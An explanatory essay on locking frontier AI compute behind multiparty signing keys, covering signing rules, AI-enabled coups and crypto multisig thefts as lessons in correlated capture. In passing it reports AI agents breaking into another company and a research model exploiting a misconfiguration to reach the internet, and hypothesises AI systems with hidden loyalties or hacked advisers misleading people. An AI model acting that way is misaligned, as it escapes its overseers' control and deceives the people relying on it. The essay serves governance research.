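# Choosing who holds the keys to frontier AI compute

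## Compute keys and who controls frontier AI compute today

Frontier compute means the large clusters of specialised chips that companies need to train or run the most capable AI systems. Since 2020, some researchers have proposed putting a lock on it, so that the largest computations start only after several separate parties approve them. Such a lock might keep a careless company from training a dangerous system. It might also hinder a power grab, in which one person or a small group uses AI to take or keep control of a company or state beyond the lawful limits on their power.

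How well a lock of this kind works depends on who can open it. The candidates include the developers, the host government (the government of the territory where the chips are located), allied or rival states, international officials, courts, technical volunteers and ordinary citizens. Nobody has publicly put such a scheme into operation, so the evidence comes from proposals and from institutions that already share control of something dangerous or valuable.

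### Why the lock goes on the chips

Data, algorithms and computing power ("compute") are the three technical inputs to an AI system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of them to govern. Anyone who has a program or a trained model can copy it and pass it on, but chips are physical objects that owners can keep other people away from and inspectors can count. A cluster large enough for frontier training also draws so much power that it is hard to hide. A small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication depends on.

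A lock on frontier compute leaves much AI development and use unrestricted. Algorithms improve, so each year it takes less computation to reach a given level of ability. Some specialised systems also need relatively little computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, took roughly a hundredth of the computation used to train a model like GPT-4. And a finished model runs on far less hardware than its training required. The lock therefore constrains someone who wants the most capable current system much more than someone content with an older one.

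A compute key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign approvals, which the chips can check. Anyone with the matching public number can confirm that a signature is genuine but cannot forge one. A keyholder is the person or body whose approval counts, and a scheme's keyholders together form its keyholder set. A regulator also holds a key if the law requires a company to get its written consent before training, although a company that ignores the regulator is penalized afterwards rather than having its chips disabled.

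Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, worked out what the chip's side could look like. The design scatters thousands of small security circuits across each chip, each with its own usage allowance, which stands at zero when the chip powers on. The steps are these:

- The circuit generates a fresh random number, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever authorises use.
- The authoriser signs that number and sends it back as a licence.
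- The circuit checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and, if it is valid, tops up the allowance.
- Every operation uses up one unit. At zero, the circuit blocks the piece of the chip's work that it controls, such as addition or the routing of data.

An old licence is useless because the random number changes each time. A thief would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the ordinary logic beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of a current high-end chip. The lock closes by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

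Petrie's basic licence covers an amount of chip use, regardless of what the chip computes. Most discussion of keyholders assumes a more demanding version, a licence for one specified workload, which Petrie leaves for future work. The hardware is also unproven. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes tamper-proof processors that check how a chip is used, but acknowledges several unsolved technical problems. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, from when a manufacturer starts work on the hardware.

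### Where the idea came from

Critch and Krueger (2020) describe an early version, "shareable execution control", in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a list of research directions meant to lower the risk of human extinction from AI. In their example, the Alpha Institute worries about the risks that the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha gives Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology, and receives similar control over Beta's use in return. The simplest form is a computer that runs a program only after several users have entered their passwords. To avoid relying on cryptography alone, Critch and Krueger also suggest splitting a system into physical parts and giving each party one.

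The keyholders in that example are rivals, and each accepts a check on itself so that it can check the others. Critch and Krueger describe two ways this arrangement could fail. The parties may shut the system down so often that it is not worth sharing. Or, once a society depends on the system, someone who can shut it down can use that threat as a weapon. They propose giving shutdown access only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and making it revocable if abuse is suspected. They do not settle who could revoke access, and whoever could would have power over all the keyholders.

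Sastry and colleagues put the lock on the chips instead of the AI system and, for the domestic case, gave the keys to outsiders. Under the "multiparty control" they describe, several parties would use digital "votes" and "vetoes" to decide whether a large training run could start. Modified chips would begin processing only when all parties had signed the workload. They suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as possible key holders, and say the holders should have an incentive to judge the risk of a run accurately.

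They cite nuclear weapons as a precedent, describing permissive action links as security systems that require several authorised people to unlock a weapon before it can be used. The comparison makes it plausible that a lock with several keys can work for a dangerous technology. It helps less with choosing who holds the keys, because someone has to authorise the keyholders, and if a single authority does so, the lock gives little protection against that authority.

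Sastry and colleagues call their own idea speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios. It could spread power by making it harder for a lone actor to do something with huge effects on everyone else, but it could also give enormous power to each party that can veto technical advances. They cite cases in which well-meant veto rights blocked the progress they were supposed to serve. Keyholders would also need information about a run to do more than guess or rubber-stamp, but knowing everything about it would give them a company's trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest research on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a claim about a run without revealing the details behind it.

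Later work has mostly restated the mechanism. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the chips again start only once all parties have approved the workload. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares several such proposals and finds that they frame a similar goal differently. Petrie treats who authorises as outside the paper's scope and mentions domestic regulators and treaty states only as options.

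### Permitting, refusing and changing the rules

A key can carry three different powers, and a scheme can give them to different people.

The power to permit is the power to add a signature that counts towards starting a run. Someone attempting a power grab needs this power if the attempt depends on a run that others would not approve.

A keyholder refuses a run by withholding a signature. If licences expire, refusing to renew one also ends a run already under way, but only when the current licence runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not shut down a cluster. A keyholder who discovers something alarming may therefore have to wait days for the run to stop. The rule for stopping a run can also differ from the rule for starting one. Critch and Krueger imagine some systems that shut down only when every overseer agrees, and others that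 any single overseer can stop.

The power to change the rules includes deciding who the keyholders are, how many must sign and which computations need a signature. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a chip accepts an update to its rules only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, have authorised it. Different kinds of update could need approval from different stakeholders, and an update could change the conditions for accepting later ones. Whoever controls the update process can therefore acquire the other two powers at any time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* leaves open who that should be, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

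A designer could avoid the problem by making the system unchangeable. Petrie's off-switch partly does this by fixing the public keys in the circuit at manufacture, so no one can change them later. But replacing a corrupt or careless keyholder then requires either transferring control of the old private key or making new chips.

### The signing rule

The signing rule determines which combinations of keyholders can start a run. An "m-of-n" rule lets any m of the n holders do so. For example, if a developer, a regulator, an auditor, an allied state and a court hold keys under a 3-of-5 rule, any of the ten possible trios can start a run. Blocking the run takes three refusals, because after only two the other three holders can still sign. In general, it takes m signatures to start a run and n − m + 1 refusals to block it.

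| Signing rule | Signatures that start a run | Refusals that block it | Keys that can go missing without freezing the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The two middle columns add up to n + 1, so for each extra signature a plotter needs, an obstructor needs one fewer refusal. The bottom row is the unanimous rule that Sastry and colleagues describe, and their worry about the power of every veto-holder fully applies to it. Under 3 of 5, no single holder has a veto.

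Losing a key has the same effect as a permanent refusal. Petrie notes that an attacker who destroyed every key would disable the chips for good, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and requiring a quorum of independent parties to guard against theft.

Now suppose that three of the five signatures are also enough to change the rules. Three holders could then sign one update that removes the other two, and another that lets a single holder sign alone. The 3-of-5 rule for runs would protect nobody, because three holders could change it. Requiring all five signatures for a change would prevent this, but it would also let each holder block their own removal.

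### Who decides in late 2026

For frontier training the rule at present is, in effect, 1 of 1. The developer decides, and the training pauses of 2026 illustrate how.

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and that early evidence suggested a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI set the "Critical" threshold itself, in its Preparedness Framework, and also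 judged whether a model met it and decided how to respond.

OpenAI paused training for a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published vulnerabilities on 22 October that they had found in an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.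 The two organisations could inspect the safeguards and publish their findings, but OpenAI did not need their approval to resume training, which had already been running for three weeks when they published.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed with a delay of its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. The company postponed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next model until at least January. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, but the company itself will decide in January whether to extend the delay, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest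 AI model* quotes Amodei as writing that he believes AI can be built safely and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", which leaves the decision to stop with Anthropic alone.

These pauses are evidence in the developers' favour, because both companies gave up time that they value highly. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That competitive pressure is also a reason to doubt that restraint will last, and *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (Diario TI) reports that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. A more important limitation is that all of these episodes are refusals. They provide little evidence of what would happen if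 a company's leaders wanted a run for their own purposes, because under a 1-of-1 rule they would not need any outsider's approval.

A cloud provider can cut off a developer that rents its chips, which is the closest thing today to a key held by someone outside the developer. Sastry and colleagues would not leave decisions about access to cloud providers, who profit from granting too much access.

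Amodei himself argues that self-regulation is not enough. The principles for legislation that Diario TI summarises include a power for regulators to block training runs, releases or internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk. That would add a second keyholder who could refuse. But if a regulator with this power does nothing, the run goes ahead, whereas chips with a chip-level lock stop unless they get a fresh licence. This difference matters a good deal if the regulator is slow, short of staff or under pressure.

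## How the choice of keyholders decides which power grabs are blocked

A regulator with a key could hinder a chief executive who wanted to seize power, but would be little help against a head of state who could give the regulator orders. Choosing keyholders therefore requires judging who might attempt a power grab and whom they could already command.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is the most detailed account of how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. It concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the most likely instigators are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, but they make no claim about how many of them would want to try.

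### How AI would help someone seize power

A coup today needs many helpers, and they can refuse. Several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) argues that their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could weaken that check. First, leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that openly obey them alone. A head of state is often also the formal head of the military, which gives him a respectable reason to ask that military AI obey him.

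Second, AI systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. A chief executive might tell the company's AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would then pass the loyalty to the next, until one was running military equipment. At present this would take a lot of technical work by employees who would probably notice what they were doing. But the work would require fewer employees as companies automate their research, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds that they are already delegating a growing share of that research to AI agents.

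The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a system, if each copy used as much computation as a human brain. (The range is so wide because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of 10,000.) An executive or official could demand unmonitored use of these copies, citing productivity or national security. A lock on compute affects this risk factor most directly, because a plotter with few chips can run few copies.

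Someone with these advantages could give orders to autonomous weapons, activate a loyalty hidden in them, hack them, or have an automated workforce secretly build new ones. A small force might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. AI could also help with an executive coup, in which a head of state removes the checks on his power from within the political system.

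In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps at roughly 40% each, then wondered whether the total should be higher because companies and governments offer separate routes to a coup. The estimate is too rough to guide the design of a lock, but his reasoning suggests that a design should address both routes.

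### Spreading the authority to decide

Davidson and colleagues want more people to have a say over AI development. Within companies, they suggest strong independent boards and keeping human employees involved even after AI could replace them. Between countries, they suggest formal agreements, or simply support for AI development and chip production in several places. They consider contracts between companies and governments especially promising, because these are relatively easy to arrange and could let each side veto particularly dangerous projects. They also suggest that AI research projects using a lot of compute could need sign-off from more people, which is close to a signing rule.

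Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader who wants power could abolish these arrangements first, but they argue that some arrangements, such as contract terms, need another party's consent to change, and that many potential plotters would act only if an opportunity came their way. The second point applies fairly well to a compute lock. Under a 1-of-1 rule, a chief executive with a capable enough system already has the opportunity. If she needs outside signatures for every large run, she has to plan ahead and approach people who might report her.

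Davidson and colleagues also warn against merging frontier AI development into a single national project. Outsiders would lack AI good enough to check the project's systems for secret loyalties, and the government and military would depend on one supplier. However, a single project might reduce competitive pressure and improve security against theft. If a government starts one anyway, they want legislative committees, courts and ideally allied nations to oversee it, and suggest that the legislature could approve top appointments and removals. This last suggestion concerns the appointing power (the right to choose, renew or remove a keyholder), which matters because an overseer adds little protection if the project's leader can dismiss them.

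On AXRP, Davidson qualified the warning. He thinks current safeguards are so poor that a central project carefully designed to prevent coups could reduce the risk, although several regulated projects would probably reduce it further. With two companies, each could check the other's AI for secret loyalties. One company's system could run a military robot while the other's had the ability to shut it down.

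In December 2025, Hadshar told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that government oversight of AI companies may make a company coup less likely but make it easier for officials to abuse their position. If a lock needs signatures from both the developer and the host government's executive branch, neither can start a run alone. But the executive can threaten to refuse every run by a company that won't cooperate, and so obtain the developer's signature for the executive's own project.

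Forethought's 2026 proposals focus on abuse by governments, where existing checks are weak. Contracts often bar companies from keeping data on how a government uses their AI, and legislatures often lack access and technical capacity. Forethought proposes that autonomous weapons should need authorisation from several parties. It also proposes a plan for a government-led AI project with a multi-stakeholder board, mandatory outside audits and powers that expire. Forethought wants the plan written in advance because governments would probably create such a project in a crisis, when they tend to use whatever template exists.

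*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assigns a geopolitics division within the project to prepare responses to internal power grabs, military threats and the theft of models. This would help against a power grab by the project's leader only if the leader could not replace the division's staff or ignore its plans.

### The blocking test

Each of these arrangements blocks a power grab only if the keyholders whom the people attempting it have captured cannot together satisfy the signing rule. A captured keyholder signs or refuses as someone else wishes, because of appointment, payment, pressure or deception.

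An m-of-n rule blocks a power grab only if the grabber controls fewer than m keyholders. We cannot tell from that limit which keyholders a particular person could capture together.

Cryptographers faced the same problem when they studied how to divide a secret among several people, some of whom might be dishonest. They call the collection of groups that can recover the secret its access structure. *General adversaries in unconditional multi party computation* credits Ito, Saito and Nishizeki, and also Benaloh and Leichter, with extending this idea beyond simple thresholds in the 1980s, so that a designer could choose exactly which groups can recover the secret.

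Hirt and Maurer then did something similar for the attackers. Most earlier work on joint computation assumed that an attacker could corrupt up to a fixed fraction of the participants. Hirt and Maurer instead let the attacker corrupt any group from a list drawn up in advance, called the adversary structure (Lampkins and Ostrovsky, 2013, *Communication-Efficient MPC for General Adversary Structures*). *Compact Adversary Structures* (Hirt, 2016) gives an example with seven participants, where the earlier approach assumes that any three may be corrupt and Hirt and Maurer's approach names the groups that may be corrupt together.

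*Strongly Multiplicative and 3-Multiplicative Linear Secret Sharing Schemes* (2008) defines an access structure, the groups that can reconstruct a secret, and an adversary structure, the groups an adversary might corrupt. Blocking a power grab requires that no group appear in both. A designer can check this by listing the groups that one person might capture and confirming that none of them can start a run.

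In *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*, Hirt and Maurer also proved a limit on what any design can achieve. If the corrupt participants follow the procedure and only pool what they learn, participants can compute something together with perfect security exactly when no two groups on the list cover all the participants. If the corrupt participants can also break the procedure, no three groups on the list may cover everyone.

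The two-group limit applies to keyholders for a simpler reason. Suppose a designer wants a rule under which no group on the list can start a run by itself, and no group on the list can freeze the chips by refusing. Suppose also that two groups on the list, A and B, together include every keyholder. If everyone in A refuses, the remaining keyholders must be able to start a run, or A could freeze the chips. But the remaining keyholders all belong to B, so B can start a run by itself. No signing rule avoids this, so the designer has to accept one of the two dangers or find keyholders who are harder to capture together.

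### Seven holders and four signatures

Suppose that any four of these seven holders can start a run:

- the developer
- the data-centre owner
- the executive branch of the host government
- a court in the host country
- an allied state
- an international body
- a panel of the host country's citizens

A chief executive wants a run that would help her take over the government. She controls the developer, and the data-centre owner does what she asks because she is its largest customer. That gives her two signatures, but the scheme blocks her because she needs two more from holders who don't answer to her.

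A head of state tries next. He directs the executive, and emergency powers let him command both companies, which gives him three of the four signatures he needs. If the court's judges, whom he appointed, sign as he wishes, he has the fourth, and the run starts with genuine signatures. A 4-of-7 rule can withstand the capture of any three keyholders, but here he controls four. The other three cannot block him, because blocking takes four refusals.

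Raising the threshold to 5 of 7 would stop the head of state until he captured one more holder, but it would also let any three holders halt every run. A grouped rule, which requires signatures from particular groups as well as a total, is more precise. Suppose the scheme still needs four signatures, but at least one must come from the allied state or the international body. Of the 35 possible sets of four signers, this rules out only the five that contain neither of those holders. The head of state's set is one of the five, so the rule blocks him.

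The drawback is that the allied state and the international body can now together block any run, even if the other five holders agree. Blocking previously took four holders. The two might demand chips, money or political concessions in return for a signature.

Letting the citizen panel supply the required signature would remove this joint veto. But if the head of state could influence the choice of panel members, he could add their signature to the four he already has, without needing a foreign keyholder. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to capture the panel, compared with how likely the two outside holders are to abuse their veto.

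Amending the scheme must also require the outside signature, or the head of state's four keyholders could remove that requirement.

The list of captured keyholders also has to include any who have been captured without anyone noticing. Imagine that the court, the panel and the international body all use the developer's AI to assess requests. If that AI is secretly loyal to the chief executive, its advice could win her three more signatures, for a total of five. Davidson and colleagues describe a similar danger in the military, where plotters hack an AI adviser that most personnel use and have it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. A scheme that seems well balanced can therefore fail if several keyholders rely on the same AI supplier.

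### Five grabs against the seven holders

The table applies the test to five kinds of power grab. "Blocked" means only that the grabber cannot get a new run approved. The second column is a judgement about who would probably cooperate, which would differ from country to country.

| Grab | Holders likely to cooperate | Any 4 of 7 | 4 of 7, including the allied state or international body |
|---|---|---|---|
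| Company coup | Developer, data-centre owner | Blocked | Blocked |
| Executive coup | Developer, data-centre owner, host executive, host court | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Military coup, once officers hold the government | The same four, perhaps also the citizen panel | Succeeds | Blocked |
| One nation's dominance over others | All five domestic holders | Succeeds | Blocked unless an outside holder joins in |
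| Keyholders' own abuse of refusal | Whoever gains from a halt | Takes any four refusals | Takes two refusals, if both outside holders refuse |

A company could also seize power without the army. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes how a developer's internal AI systems could gather enough wealth and resources to take over other centres of power. Running those systems would take a great many chips, so a lock that covered only training would only partly block this route.

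Officers planning a military coup control none of the seven keys. They gain the keys by seizing the government, and by then weapons already in service may have decided the outcome. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose sharing control of the weapons themselves. Different officers could command separate small groups of weapons, or orders to large groups could require approval from several people.

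A signing rule has one advantage over the usual checks on a coup, which is that it counts silence as refusal. Davidson told AXRP, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, that military plotters succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won. They may gather the senior commanders and announce that all of them support the coup. If nobody objects, the silence helps the plotters, whereas keyholders who stay silent until they see who wins are withholding signatures that the plotters need. Fear can still move keyholders to sign, especially if they live within reach of the new rulers.

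One nation could dominate others without anyone capturing the keyholders, because domestic holders might sign willingly if they expected their country to benefit. Davidson thinks a United States with several centres of power would be less likely to dominate the world than one under a dictator, partly because its companies would compete to sell AI abroad and its political groups would value other democracies. If he is right, blocking an executive coup also gives other countries some protection. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says that a state that wins a race to superintelligence might itself then face a "snap coup" by whoever controls the system.

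An allied state with a key gives only moderate protection against dominance, because the host country can offer it a share of the gains. A rival state has a much stronger reason to refuse. *How to make the future better* favours multilateral or widely distributed governance for any project to build superintelligence, and suggests modelling it on Intelsat, the US-led international organisation that built a satellite communications network.

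In the last row, the designer counts refusals instead of signatures. Obstruction can also serve a coup, because a company or government that already has the most capable system, and enough unlocked chips to run it, would gain by stopping everyone else from catching up.

### Grabs that no keyholder set can stop

Keyholders have no power over chips without a lock. Petrie and Aarne estimate that locked chips would take years to displace older ones, and a plotter could use the older ones in the meantime. Other countries might never adopt the lock. Someone with a copy of a finished model might run it on enough unlocked chips to do serious damage. A commander who orders deployed robots to surround a parliament needs no new computation on a frontier cluster.

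The keyholders may also approve the training run that makes a power grab possible. A chief executive who wanted to train a disloyal model would present it as the company's next product, and all seven holders might sign in good faith. Davidson and colleagues point out that some preparations for a coup resemble legal activities such as lobbying, and that people have to find software vulnerabilities before they can either repair or exploit them. Even an explicit request to train a model with a hidden loyalty could be legitimate, because researchers who audit AI systems may need such models to test their methods.

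Keyholders could demand more evidence before they license a training run, and again before they license the finished model's use. Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors see a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code, and that several people review all the code used in development. They also suggest recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that people can later check whether someone has altered it. Requiring these checks would make deception harder, but auditors with weaker AI than the developer's might miss a well-hidden loyalty, and two reviewers who conspire could write and approve the code that creates one. Expiring licences give keyholders another chance to refuse if someone has discovered the problem by then.

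Some concentrations of power might not involve any run that a keyholder would refuse. Hadshar sketched one for Qureshi in which the United States still holds elections, but AI systems from large technology companies help to select the candidates and shape what voters believe. A small group decides foreign policy and investment in private, while generous state payments keep the public content. Every run involved could be an ordinary commercial one that each keyholder had good reason to approve.

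## Three thefts that show how keyholders can be captured together

Cryptocurrency businesses already use signing rules much like the ones proposed for compute. In an arrangement called a multisig, several people or computers must sign before money moves, so that a single stolen key cannot empty an account. Thieves attack multisigs to steal very large sums, and the victims often publish reports on what went wrong.

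At Ronin in 2022, Bybit in 2025 and Drift in 2026, the thieves satisfied the signing rule with valid signatures, which they got by exploiting something the signers had in common. This is correlated capture, in which one cause captures several keyholders. The law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) notes that Drift's attackers exploited weak governance rather than errors in computer code, as did the attackers of another project, Kelp DAO, which lost about $292 million later the same month.

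### Ronin: one company and an old permission

The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain network for its online game, Axie Infinity. Users moved money between Ronin and the larger Ethereum network through a "bridge". The bridge had nine computers called validators, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) reports that on 23 March 2022 an attacker obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. Sky Mavis raised $150 million from investors and added its own funds to repay users.

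Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. According to the post-mortem, Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the attacker deceived one employee, got into the company's systems and from there reached all four. The fifth signature came from a validator run by Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Axie DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign some transactions on its behalf. The two ended the arrangement in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

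Four signers had the same operator, and the fifth had lent that operator its signature, so a thief had to compromise only one organisation instead of the two or more required on paper.

Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals, and the stolen funds left with valid signatures, so nothing looked wrong. Keyholders for compute could miss a fraudulent licence in the same way unless each received a record of every licence issued, including those they did not sign.

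The threshold was only five of nine because some validators fell behind the network or stalled. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised it to eight. An attacker with the same five validators would then need three more, but any two validators could block every withdrawal by stalling or withholding approval, so a company running four could freeze the bridge on its own.

### Bybit: one screen for every signer

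On 21 February 2025, thieves took ether worth $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that major news outlets called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. The account required at least three signers, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025).

The signers all worked for Bybit and used the same tool. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that Bybit relied on software from an outside supplier, Safe, to carry out these transactions. In a press release, Bybit said that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's credentials and used Safe's systems to trick the signers into approving a transaction they did not intend. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation called the attack unprecedented in scale and sophistication.

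Two forensic firms found no sign of a break-in to Bybit's systems. Bybit hired both firms and had an interest in that finding, but Bybit says a statement from Safe supports it. If the finding is right, the signers kept their keys safe and acted honestly, and the thieves still captured the signers. A fourth or a tenth signer would have helped little if each had looked at the same false display.

Keyholders for compute would depend even more on what others show them, because they can't tell what a training run is for by looking at a data centre. They would rely on a description of the run, test results and perhaps an auditor's report. If all of this reached them through the developer's own website, whoever controlled the website could obtain every signature.

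Some of the keyholders therefore need another way to check what they are signing. Under a 5-of-9 rule, blocking a run takes five refusals, so if only two holders check independently and refuse without telling the others, the remaining seven can still supply five signatures. A duty to warn all the others would make each careful holder much more useful.

### Drift: two signatures and a shared way of working

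Drift was an exchange on the Solana blockchain. A five-member Security Council controlled its most important settings, and any two members could act. Thieves took over the council's powers on 1 April 2026. Early reports put the loss at about $285 million, and Drift's *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026) later put it at $295 million.

Mondaq's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) describes how the thieves got two council members to unknowingly sign transactions that handed over administrative control. Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quotes Drift's first statement, which called the event a "rapid takeover" of the council's administrative powers. The two signatures gave the thieves the power to change the rules, so they needed no further approval from the council to empty the exchange, which they did within minutes.

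The approach had taken much longer. In an early statement, Drift (2026) said that people posing as a trading firm first met its contributors at a conference in autumn 2025. Over the next six months, they met contributors again in several countries, discussed trading strategies and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They also shared links to software they claimed to be building, as Drift says trading firms normally do.

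The signers here probably shared their industry's way of working, in which people make contacts at conferences, continue in group chats and try out each other's software. This is less certain than the shared cause at Ronin or Bybit. Drift called its findings preliminary, and outsiders can't match the two signatures to particular contributors because the public documents don't name the council's members.

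According to Blockworks' *Velocity Token Transparency Filing*, the first council members also shared an appointer, the Drift Foundation, and holders of Drift's token elected replacements. Council meetings needed a quorum of three members, but two signatures were enough to use the council's powers. The council had moved to this 2-of-5 arrangement on 26 March, six days before the theft, and had set no timelock, which is a compulsory delay between approval and effect during which someone might notice a mistake.

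Drift has since announced a new group of signers. It says that each will check a transaction outside the main signing interface before signing it on a dedicated device, and that the new arrangement will have timelocks. These measures address the shared software and the lack of time. The new signers will come from several parts of the Solana industry, including security and core infrastructure, and from Drift's own contributors. They will have different jobs, but many are likely to know the same people and have a stake in the same blockchain.

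### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose nine keyholders control a cluster, any five can start a run, and a plotter has a 10% chance of capturing each of them. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody has the data to estimate it. If capturing one holder makes it no easier to capture another, the chance of capturing exactly k of the nine is

C(9, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(9 − k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders from nine. For five holders this is 126 × 0.00001 × 0.6561, or 0.0827%. Exactly six adds 0.0061%, and seven or more adds another 0.0003%. The total is about 0.09%, or roughly 1 in 1,100.

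Reliability engineers face a similar problem with backup equipment. One flood could disable all three cooling pumps at a power station, even if each pump rarely fails. Engineers can account for this with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β (beta) of each component's chance of failure comes from causes that disable every component at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component at a time.

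Now let β be one tenth. Each keyholder still has a 10% chance of capture, but one percentage point of it comes from a cause that takes all nine. The calculation has four steps:

1. The shared cause occurs with a probability of 1%. When it does, the plotter has all nine signatures.
2. In the other 99% of cases, the plotter has to capture the holders separately. For each holder's total risk to remain 10%, the separate risk must be 9.09%, because 1% + (99% × 9.09%) = 10%.
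3. Putting 9.09% into the formula in place of 10% gives a 0.0572% chance of capturing five or more.
4. Multiplying this by 99% gives 0.0566%, and adding the 1% from the shared cause gives about 1.06%.

That is about twelve times the risk with independent holders, although no individual holder has become easier to capture. Almost 95% of the risk now comes from the shared cause.

Raising the threshold or adding holders achieves little if the shared cause also affects the new holders, as the table shows.

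| Signing rule | Chance of capture if holders are independent | Chance if a tenth of each holder's risk is shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 1.06% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.000008% | 1.00% |
| 11 of 21 | 0.00014% | 1.00% |

Going from 5 of 9 holders to 11 of 21 makes capture more than 600 times less likely if the holders are independent, but it barely changes the risk with the shared cause, because no number of holders can bring that risk below 1%. Halving the shared part of the risk helps much more, lowering the risk of capture to 0.57% with the original nine holders.

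The beta-factor model is crude, because a shared cause may capture some holders and miss others, as it did at Ronin. Suppose that Sky Mavis, which held four of the nine validators, had a 10% chance of being compromised, and that the other five each had a separate 10% chance. A thief who had compromised Sky Mavis would need only one more signature, and the chance that at least one of the other five had also been compromised is 41%. The overall risk is then about 4.1%, or 46 times the figure for nine independent holders. The forgotten permission raised it to 10%, because it gave anyone who compromised Sky Mavis the fifth signature as well, which was enough to meet the 5-of-9 rule.

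Ronin named its small number of validators as the root cause of the attack. It planned to have 21 within three months, with a long-term goal of more than 100. Whether adding validators would help depends on who runs the new ones. If Sky Mavis kept four of 21 validators, the other 17 were independent and a withdrawal needed 11 signatures, the risk would fall from 4.1% to about 0.008%. Most of that benefit would disappear if the same cause could compromise both Sky Mavis and the 12 new validators.

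Part of Drift's problem was simply that it required only two of five signatures, which is weak even if the signers have nothing in common. If each holder independently has a 10% risk of being captured, a plotter has an 8.1% chance of getting at least two signatures. Requiring a third would cut that chance to 0.86%.

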